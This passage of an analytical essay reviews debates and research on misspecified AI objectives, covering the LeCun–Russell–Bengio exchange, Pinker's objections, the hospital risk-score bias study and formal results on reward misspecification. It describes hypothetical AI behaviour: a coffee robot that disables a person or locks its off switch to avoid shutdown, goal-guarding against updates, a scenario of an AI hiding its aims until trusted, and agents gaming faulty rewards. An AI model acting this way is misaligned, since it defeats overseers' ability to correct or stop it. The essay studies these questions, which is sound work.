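Narayanan and Kapoor's best modern example is self-driving cars, where they believe that differences in safety helped to cause differences in success. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture, introduced its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results. It lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla has also been aggressive, and faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators played a small but useful part, because companies knew that they could lose their licences.

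This is evidence against the idea that the least careful competitor always wins. But it comes from four companies that differed in more than their attitude to safety, and the essay leaves open how much Tesla's approach will hurt it. The penalties also came after accidents, which is tolerable when an accident involves one car and the company can't do much more damage before somebody stops it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company might be so large and powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, and they regard such concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents.

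They agree with Branwen that if a person must approve every action, the person will usually become a rubber stamp, or the product will lose to what they call "a less safe solution". But they see many options between approving every action and not supervising at all. A company can monitor a system and step in only when it behaves unusually, give it the minimum access it needs, or make its actions reversible. They expect businesses to do this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They also argue that a system that takes instructions too literally would fail in less important jobs first.

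They see no straightforward reason for countries to race either, because a country that allows unsafe AI products will suffer most of the accidents itself. There was no race to build nuclear power stations comparable to the race for nuclear weapons, and public fear of accidents held nuclear power back. However, they exclude military AI, which includes the kind of machine that worried Wiener most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that officials in a future race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

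Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media turned out differently from self-driving cars. Recommendation algorithms choose what people see, and critics blame them for many social problems. TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more heavily on such algorithms. Market forces arguably didn't align the companies' revenues with the public good, and regulators were slow to act.

They suggest two reasons for the difference. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually establish what happened, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. But nobody can say with confidence whether an app made a teenager depressed, or which one, after years of using several, and researchers still disagree about the effects in general. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. Progress was slow even there, because in the early decades of the car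 people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

AI agents could cause harm of either kind. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer will soon find out and know whom to blame, so the supplier has good reason to prevent it. But if thousands of companies let agents choose suppliers, screen job applicants and draft policy, and people slowly lose the ability to do these things or to question the results, no particular agent will have caused an accident. The losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be of this second kind, for which customers and courts would find it hard to punish anyone.

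## Would anyone be so careless? The dispute of 2018 and 2019

A company that expects no punishment for a faulty AI system might still refuse to release one, because its engineers are competent and don't want to hurt anyone. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made roughly this argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and again in 2019 in a collection of essays on Wiener's ideas. Later that year, some of the best-known AI researchers argued about it in a Facebook thread.

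### Brilliant designers and foolish mistakes

In his essay for the collection, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker gives examples much like Wiener's. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and one told to make people happy might put everybody on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they assume that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would make elementary mistakes about what people had asked for.

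Pinker argues that engineers can't forget to give an AI the ability to balance conflicting goals or to work out what a speaker means, because those abilities are intelligence. But a system can balance only the goals it has. A delivery planner with a small penalty for each van balances the number of vans against the parcels delivered very well, and still exhausts the drivers because their fatigue isn't part of its goal.

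The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly objected that a program smart enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), much as Bostrom had, that the machine might be well aware of those problems, but they would be "none of its concern" if its objective left them out. Pinker's argument therefore applies mainly to a machine that misreads its instructions.

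Pinker's point about people has better evidence. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed designs and rules. Pinker complains that people who fear AI write as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers will suddenly give untested machines total control of the physical world. In a letter printed in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he adds that nobody builds complex technology to achieve one goal regardless of everything else, and that even his Cuisinart food processor has a safety guard. He accuses Russell of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then saying that it needs them.

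Russell answers that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and finding ways to prevent it. On that view, someone who asks about the food processor's guard is taking part in the safety culture rather than ignoring it. He adds that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Pinker attributes the improvement to engineers learning from accident statistics, so many accidents had to happen first. A society can learn from a thousand car crashes because most of its people survive to study them. The improvement is therefore reassuring about faults that appear early and on a small scale, but not about a fault whose first serious accident leaves nobody able to learn from it.

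Pinker also argues in the essay that a hostile AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because people would have to build its processors, supply its electricity and connect it to machinery. His solution to a malevolent computer that controls everything and that nobody can tamper with is "Don't build one." That is sound advice, but it assumes that the builders would recognise such a machine beforehand.

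### The coffee robot

The 2019 exchange began with an article in *Scientific American* by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell replied when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the discussion that followed.

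Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions and collects rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person nearby will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell said the robot's best plan must include pressing the button, and called this "a simple mathematical observation."

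Suppose the reward is 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and the chance of being switched off is 0.01. If the robot leaves the person alone, it delivers the coffee 99 times in 100, for an average reward of 0.99. If it presses the button, it always delivers the coffee and gets a reward of 1. The robot therefore presses the button to gain 0.01, even though it has no wish to survive and dislikes nobody.

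A small change can reverse the choice.

| What the designer or the world adds | Leaving the person alone | Pressing the button | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1 | Presses |
| A penalty of 0.005 for pressing | 0.99 | 0.995 | Presses |
| A penalty of 0.05 for pressing | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leaves the person alone |
| A 0.05 chance that other people retaliate and the coffee never arrives | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leaves the person alone |
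| No button | 0.99 | Impossible | Leaves the person alone |

Any penalty above 0.01, or any chance of retaliation above 0.01, is enough. Zador raised retaliation, arguing that killing people is very risky for the robot unless it is all-powerful. He compared Russell's plan to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, a correct but unnatural solution. Removing the button is the simplest form of the power objection, and it works whatever the robot's objective is.

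Russell claimed only that pressing the button was best in the model as he defined it, and Zador objected that this definition left out most of the world. Russell is right that a harmful plan may follow from a harmless-sounding objective, even if nobody has built in anything like ambition. LeCun and Zador are also right that we can learn little from this about real robots until we know what else they value, what they can do and who would stop them.

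The safeguard is also harder to get right than it looks from these numbers. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot needn't kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that we also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. Suppose the coffee robot can lock a cover over the switch. Locking it guarantees the coffee, so it is worth 1 even if there is a penalty of 100 for pressing the button. The designer has protected the person from the button but can no longer stop the robot.

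The penalty also has to grow with the amount the robot stands to lose. Suppose the robot expects to deliver 10,000 coffees over its working life, and would deliver none of them if it were switched off this morning. A 0.01 chance of being switched off then reduces its expected deliveries by 100. A penalty of 50 would be ample if only one coffee were at stake, but here it doesn't stop the robot from pressing the button.

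Russell's own remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its objective, so that it avoids disturbing things whose value it doesn't know. The coffee robot can illustrate one way this might work. Suppose the person would switch it off only if fetching the coffee was about to do damage worth −10, perhaps because a child is in the way, and the robot knows this. There is still a 0.01 chance of it. Pressing the button is now worth

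(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −10) = 0.89

Leaving the person alone is still worth 0.99, because the person prevents the damage. This gives the robot a reason to let the person interfere, but only if it believes the person will do so for good reasons and cares about the damage once it learns of it.

### LeCun's five points

The first of LeCun's replies to the coffee robot example was that the robot no longer has an interest in self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. This reply doesn't work for a robot with standing orders. It also doesn't address Russell's example, in which the robot disables the person on the way to the coffee, before the delivery.

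He then argued that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a super-intelligent and super-powerful machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguard terms, which he compared to building cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be odd to give a robot the ability to kill people without giving it priorities that put human life above coffee. Another participant, Richard Mallah, answered that there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong financial reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

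Rossi was more optimistic than Russell about making an AI system's values match people's, but she said it was a research challenge and not easy. This weakens the comparison with cars, because any carmaker can buy a brake that works. A car also has no reason to disconnect its brakes, whereas Russell's robot gains by disabling the person who might stop it. LeCun thought instrumental goals of this kind were much weaker than built-in ones, and mentioned orangutans, which aren't social animals and don't try to dominate one another. The coffee robot's instrumental goal is indeed weak, worth only 0.01, but its strength depends on how much the robot has to lose, as the 10,000 coffees show.

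LeCun's third reply, probably his best, was that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when a machine behaved badly. People already do this for one another through education and law, and he expected it to be much easier with machines because engineers can alter their objectives directly. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a system's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it.

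Omohundro argued that a capable system has reason to protect its present goal, so it may treat an update as an obstacle. Bengio, who was moderating the discussion, raised a problem that arises even if the system doesn't resist. He wrote that when the agents were only individual people, the damage from a badly chosen rule was limited and local. As agents become more powerful and intelligent, they find it easier to exploit a gap in their objective, and each gap does more damage, which leaves less time to notice and respond. LeCun said that laws occasionally fail to control corporations and governments, and that this was a more immediate existential threat than AI. He meant to put AI in proportion, but he was also describing failures of the correction mechanism he was recommending.

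His fourth point was that even the most intelligent machine is limited by physics, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus, he noted, can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. This seems right about a machine in a known building with a power cable, but it applies less well to software that runs in many places or that people have come to depend on. Russell argues that people could no more "just switch it off", if the machine were superintelligent, than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. That comparison assumes that the machine is already as superior to people in the real world as AlphaGo is on the board, and somebody could unplug it long before it reached that point.

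Finally, LeCun proposed building a second machine solely to neutralise the dangerous one. He said that with similar computing resources it would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. This is reasonable for chess, where the rules limit what the opponent can do, but a machine guarding against a general system has a much less specialised job, since it must deal with whatever the other system tries.

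Russell called the guardians "frankly terrifying" and said the National Rifle Association would approve. Bengio took him to mean that people could end up worse off, because the guardians would have weapons and might also have faulty objectives. LeCun replied that he was thinking of a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems. He also suggested that one AI could help set another's objective, as in a generative adversarial network, where one program produces images and a second, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. Bengio, whose research group had helped invent the method, warned that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other program trains against it, that program can end up producing only the kind of output the judge scores highest. A guardian would therefore have to keep learning too, and somebody would have to check what it learned.

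Bengio thought the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. Bengio didn't offer the figure as an estimate, but it explains Russell's attitude, because a one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average.

By the end, LeCun had narrowed the dispute. He proposed that everyone could agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought the remaining disagreement was over the chance of accidentally building a system that had a bad objective, was powerful enough to threaten humanity, and could not be modified. This position allows that sensible people could write a bad objective,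 and it makes the danger depend on whether they can still correct the system once they have seen the fault.

### Facebook's news feed

LeCun gave an example of a successful correction from his own company, Facebook. Several years earlier, it had stopped maximising click-throughs, the number of times users click on what the site shows them. About two years earlier, it had also stopped using time spent in its app as a criterion. It had taken measures against clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts directly from publishers.

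Russell replied that this "makes my point for me." Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. The platform wasn't especially intelligent, but it was extremely powerful because it connected with billions of people for hours every day. Competent engineers had therefore given a faulty objective enormous reach, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. LeCun thought the story was unremarkable because the company had taken measures to correct the side effects that appeared.

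Russell is right that capable people would deploy a wrong objective widely. LeCun was talking about machines that were both super-intelligent and super-powerful, so he could reply that people would take more care with those. But Facebook's engineers chose a sensible-looking measure for a product that then became very large. They didn't set out to give a dangerous objective control of anything, whereas people who raise the power objection usually imagine a much more deliberate decision.

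LeCun was right that people could correct the objective, since Facebook replaced its criteria and the feed did not prevent the change. The example is weaker evidence that the new criteria were good. Russell assumed that the feed was still optimising something fixed, inside a corporation that was maximising profit, and he said this was why "we cannot switch it off." Facebook could literally have switched the feed off at any time, but it didn't because it made its money from the feed.

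Russell also argues that click-through algorithms learn to manipulate people's preferences, which is a more specific fear than the familiar complaint that they reward bad articles. For example, a reader might click on 12 of every 100 local news stories and 10 of every 100 angry political ones, but a month of angry stories might raise the second rate to 20. Over two months, with 100 stories in each, local news would get 24 clicks and the angry stories would get 30. A system that counts only the next click would show local news, while one that learns to maximise clicks over both months would show the angry stories and change the reader's preferences.

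Russell blames this for disastrous effects on democracy. That claim is harder to establish, and the exchange contains no measurements that would settle it. He explained that such harm might persist because officials can measure and tax a factory's pollution but find it very hard to put a price on changes in what people believe and want.

### The hospital algorithm

Researchers published better measurements of a less famous case in *Science* the same month as Russell's article. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so the hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software is applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

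Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software used a year of a patient's insurance records, but not the patient's race, to predict how much their care would cost the next year. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those in roughly the top half.

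Cost is a fairly natural proxy for illness because sick people usually need expensive care, but it reflects only the care they receive. The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had more difficulty getting treatment. The software therefore scored them as if they were healthier. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

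Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the Black share of the automatically selected group would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if the hospital gave places above the threshold to sicker Black patients instead of healthier white ones until the gap in health disappeared.

They then contacted the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients there had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than they would have had at the rates of white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept most of the software but tried a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

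This counts against Pinker's claim that people would have to be idiots to release such a system without testing it. The software predicted cost accurately for both groups, so a company that tested it against its stated objective would have found nothing wrong. The fault appeared only when outside researchers with access to both sets of records compared the scores with a measure of health that the objective left out. By then the product was already in wide use.

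The case supports LeCun on the repair, which was quick and effective once people knew what to fix. It also shows that a system with very little access of its own can cause widespread harm. The software only produced scores, and doctors could still recommend patients it had missed. But patients who were never offered a place went unnoticed, and each hospital had reason to assume that a low score meant a healthier person.

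The news feed and the hospital software are strong evidence against the belief that builders are too sensible to give real systems wrong objectives. But neither system sought power or tried to avoid correction, so we can learn little from them about one that would.

### Pinker and Aaronson

Pinker accepts that AI systems can do harm of this sort. In an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), his list of real dangers includes systems that sort people in ways we find invidious, along with mass unemployment and systems that help to deceive people. He expects each danger to need its own combination of policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do. He dismisses theorists' worries about the side effects of giving a future AI a "preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer.

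Pinker's reason is that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many kinds as there are goals and environments. People will want the best driver or translator, and won't care whether the driver would also make a good babysitter. If he is right, the carelessness objection becomes much stronger, because nobody would build the all-purpose machine that a careless person could misuse.

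Aaronson replied by imagining an AI that responds exactly as Albert Einstein would but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also similar copies of other great scientists and writers, and thousands of them could work together, people would soon have little intellectual work left except understanding the results. Aaronson thought most people would call this superintelligence, whatever the term's exact definition.

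Pinker answered that speed helps less than it seems. If every extra assumption doubles the number of possible theories, a machine that searches a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more assumptions. Aaronson objected that he had already assumed the machine was as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through those possibilities, and had then added the speed. Pinker argued more convincingly that faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments such as clinical trials or particle accelerator runs. That would slow down a machine trying to cure cancer, but it would do less to slow one that was writing software, moving money or persuading people, which are the abilities that matter most for gaining access.

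Aaronson and Pinker continued their debate in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, arguing that being able to define and recognise such powers doesn't make them physically possible. Aaronson said that evolution had limited the human brain for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as the width of the birth canal and a shortage of energy. He asked why anyone should think the brain was close to the physical limit, and what would happen when machines could do everything important better than people can.

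Part of the disagreement was about what was likely to happen, and Pinker has turned out to be wrong about that part. He pointed out in June 2022 that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. People now use a single model for both, and for many other jobs, because companies found it worthwhile to build general systems after all.

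### Have the critics changed their minds?

Pinker still rejects the case for existential danger from AI. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him describing the case as a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined but repeated that most of the catastrophe scenarios were preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser.

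Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs no elaborate theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He also reviewed Pinker's doubts about progress since 2019 and noted that an OpenAI model had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI would remain a set of narrow gadgets. It doesn't refute the carelessness objection, since people might take more care as their systems become more capable.

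Pinker returned to the subject in November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a scenario called "AI 2027", which Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, an AI waits until people believe they have solved the problem of controlling it, brings them great prosperity, and later kills them because they have become an impediment. Pinker finds this no more believable than the older stories, but it doesn't contain the two combinations he objected to in 2019. The AI understands what people want, and people do check it before handing over control, but they are satisfied too early.

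LeCun's position has barely moved either. Judging by his continuing dispute with Bengio, he still thinks the fears are exaggerated. In a later debate between the two, according to notes on the article *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." That promise depends on developers knowing when a system is dangerous, and the company that made the hospital software didn't know it was doing harm.

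Bengio is the one who changed his mind. In 2019 he told the others that very capable machines were "not for tomorrow", and said he wasn't afraid of the research challenges, though he could understand people who were. Six years later he was leading work on AI systems without goals of their own, because he had come to see the danger as serious and much closer.

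## When does a wrong goal become catastrophic? Proofs and experiments, 2020 to 2026

A more accurate version of the hospital software would have predicted costs better and still neglected mostly the same patients. Bengio warned in 2019 that a gap in an objective does more damage as the system pursuing that objective becomes more capable. Several researchers have tried to prove when this is true and when the damage becomes catastrophic.

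### What happens to the things a goal omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, first presented in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a person who values several things and a robot whose score counts only some of them. Everything the person values draws on a shared resource, so beyond some point, getting more of one thing means getting less of another.

They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted thing at its lowest possible level. If one omitted thing were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to raise its score, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

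Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and their satisfaction is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with plenty of variety and well-being but little revenue.

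| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Score | Designers' satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Complete optimisation | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers' satisfaction rises to 20, the highest possible total, and then falls below where it began. The score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score wouldn't know when to stop.

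The final loss is modest because variety and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove under what conditions the loss has no limit. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit of revenue matters less than the one before. At least one omitted thing must also be able to fall low enough. The size of the loss therefore depends on how bad the omitted thing can get and whether the robot can push it that far. The model assumes that the robot can eventually reach whatever possible state scores best. People who make the power objection say nobody would grant a robot such wide control.

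*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a similar model and gives a condition under which optimizing a score can be catastrophic even if the score depends on everything people value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two repairs. In one, the robot changes nothing that the score omits, so any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain for the person. This is hard because the list of omitted things is long and nobody knows all of it.

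The other repair is to keep changing the goal. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the attention budget, while raising well-being from 7 to 8 uses 15. So the website's designers were right to reward revenue at the start, but should have changed the score once all four numbers reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that someone who keeps rewarding whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses can guarantee steady improvement. This supports LeCun's argument that people can correct objectives as they go. But the proof holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, which Wiener doubted, and doesn't interfere with the updates, which Omohundro doubted. The robot must also not waste resources. Without that last condition, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

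### When an omission does little damage

Many incomplete goals are harmless, such as a chess program's, which leaves out almost everything people care about. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in their October 2026 analysis that an omission is dangerous only in combination with certain tasks, environments and available actions.

They also show that an error that is small for every possible plan can do only limited harm. Suppose a planner's score is always within 5 points of a plan's true value, and the best plan is worth 80, so it scores at least 75. The planner chooses whichever plan scores highest, so its choice also scores at least 75 and is worth at least 70. The owner loses at most 10 points, twice the maximum error, however capable the planner is.

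The guarantee holds only if the score is close to the true value for every plan. A designer who tests 1,000 plans may find that the score is within 5 points each time and still not know whether it is that close for an untested plan. A stronger search is more likely to find a plan that the score badly overrates. Suppose plans are worth between 0 and 10, and the score is nearly right except for one plan in 100,000, which it overrates by 1,000. A program that compares ten plans has a one in 10,000 chance of finding an overrated plan, while one that compares a million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

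Maier and colleagues describe the general pattern. Stronger optimisation remains useful if extremely good plans are more common than extreme errors in the score. As extreme errors become relatively more common, stronger optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the harm has no limit. Whether an overrated plan is mediocre or terrible depends on what the system can do.

### Sudden drops in simulated traffic

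In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do worse with a faulty score. It was one of the first systematic experiments on the question, though the agents were tiny by today's standards. They wrote nine faulty scores for four simulations: motorway traffic, restrictions during a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They then trained neural networks of very different sizes on each score.

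On five of the nine scores, larger networks scored higher but had worse true results. In four of those five, the true result dropped suddenly at a certain network size because the agent switched to a different strategy.

The clearest example involves a car that has to join a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let the car join, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. If 20 cars all travel at 25 metres per second after the merge, the average is 25. If 19 travel at 30 and the other stays on the slip road, the average is 28.5, so the score is higher even though one car never completes its journey.

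The smaller and larger networks both controlled only the car's acceleration, so greater capability alone made the result worse. This is evidence that harm can grow even when people don't grant more power. But the limited access still limited the damage, because the worst the car could do was block a slip road.

Two of the other cases are less persuasive. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because early restrictions might be politically damaging, which their faulty score didn't account for. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. At about $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than it saved, though some patients would gladly pay more for the lower risk.

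Harmful strategies appeared even though most of the faulty scores rose and fell with the true result across the situations an agent met. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect these strategies automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, answers that score higher tend to be better. Further training can push the model towards unusual answers whose scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

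### How much would a designer have to specify?

A programmer could have fixed any of Pan and colleagues' scores after seeing the result. In March 2026, Marklund and colleagues asked how much a designer must specify beforehand to make a very capable agent safe.

Their theorems concern goals that score only outcomes, which they call *consequentialist*. Such a goal can reward an agent for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it. A goal can instead score the agent's actions, for instance by how closely they match what a person would do, but an agent trained that way has less reason to discover methods that people don't know.

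In the model, the designer fixes the goal before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest expected score. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing behaviour chosen without knowledge of the environment with a goal chosen without that knowledge.

An agent behaves ignorantly if its actions reflect no knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The best average result an agent can get by behaving ignorantly is called the *contemporary value*, because it roughly represents the world before anyone deployed the agent.

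An agent with an ignorant goal knows all about the world but pursues something unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would rearrange its surroundings to suit the function, and they might end up looking nothing like the world people live in. The best average result of pursuing such a goal is the *primordial value*. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between these two values.

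In November, the same researchers revised their definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They now measure an agent's result against two others: what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Suppose the world without the agent is worth 100 and an arbitrary arrangement of it is worth 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might leave 99.99, which is worse than having no robot but not a catastrophe. An agent that leaves 20 has undone four-fifths of what made the world good for people. The researchers reject the worst possible result as the point of comparison because it represents what a malicious agent would do. People who clear a rainforest do terrible harm to its animals, but less than if they set out to torture the animals.

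The first theorem in the March paper gives the least information that a safe goal must contain:

*I*(*w*; *g*) ≥ *d*(*T* ‖ *B*) / *a*

Here *w* is what people want, *g* is the goal the agent receives, and *I*(*w*; *g*) is the number of bits that the goal reveals about what people want. *T* is the safety threshold, and *B* is the result of pursuing an ignorant goal, plus an allowance for how much that result varies. The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and *a* is the highest attainability of any outcome. The remaining term, *d*, is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

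*d*(*T* ‖ *B*) = *T* log₂(*T*/*B*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *B*))

Suppose every outcome is either safe, worth 1, or unsafe, worth 0, and one in a hundred is safe. An agent with an ignorant goal then reaches a safe outcome 1 per cent of the time. The proof needs the allowance for variation only when some outcomes are worth less than 0, so here *B* is simply 0.01. Directing it to a safe outcome every time would take log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. If the designer will settle for half the time, *T* is 0.5 and the requirement is smaller:

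(0.5 × log₂ 50) + (0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99)) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

The designer also doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the goal must in effect include about a million alternatives. Dividing by *a* accounts for this.

| Highest attainability of any outcome | Information needed | Size as a file |
|---|---|---|
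| 1 in 2 | 4.7 bits | Less than one byte |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bits | 290 terabytes |

A company could easily supply 290 kilobytes of information, about the size of a small photograph. Supplying 290 terabytes would be much harder. A person's choice between two outcomes reveals at most one bit, so all eight billion people alive would each have to make almost 300,000 choices.

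Changing the baseline makes much less difference. If *B* is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the first number rises from 2.33 to 5.64 bits. With inputs like these, the conclusion depends almost entirely on attainability, which Marklund and colleagues discuss through an example but don't measure.

### The coding agent and its contingency plan

Marklund and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and loosens the safety thresholds to reduce outages. In the theorem, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, including every request, piece of incoming data and log. The agent could hardly ever bring about one exact record, because the weather and other people determine much of its contents. They suggest that writing down a single record might take terabytes, and that the designer might need a contingency plan of millions or billions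 of records.

The figure of terabytes seems too high. Directing an agent to some safe outcome takes far less information than writing one out, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, it takes about 6.6 bits. For it to take a terabyte, the safe share would have to be one in a number more than two trillion digits long. Safe outcomes could be that rare, since most conceivable logs are meaningless noise. But most details of a log have no bearing on safety, so a designer shouldn't have to specify them.

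The theorem doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. An agent that learned people hate a blackout on Monday couldn't infer that they would hate one on Tuesday. Nobody's preferences are like that, and the assumption matters because under it, a designer can't cover many cases with one rule.

A second theorem partly relaxes the assumption. Marklund and colleagues sort outcomes into groups. People value all outcomes within a group equally, but the groups remain independent of one another. The same formula then applies, with a group's attainability replacing an outcome's. They argue that this wouldn't help the coding agent much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. For example, if one record is impossible, its neighbours probably are too.

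That is plausible for records that differ by a few characters, but not for broad groups of records. "The grid keeps running and nobody touches the safety thresholds" covers countless records, with every kind of weather and request, and a competent agent could nearly always bring about one of them. If the group's attainability is 0.9, the formula requires only about 2.6 bits.

Marklund and colleagues could answer that people wouldn't value everything in this group equally. An agent could leave the thresholds alone and still alter the simulator or do some other harm nobody had mentioned. Excluding each of these makes the rule longer. The disagreement is about how many rules it would take before everything they permitted was acceptable, which the theorem doesn't establish. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic ways of generalising to future work.

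The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to which outcomes are possible. The November paper gives an example that makes this doubtful. People need oxygen because they evolved on Earth, where it is plentiful.

A designer also doesn't have to supply all the information by hand. A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing about what people want, and this information counts under the theorem if it shapes the model's goal. But as Bostrom pointed out, a system can know what people want without aiming at it.

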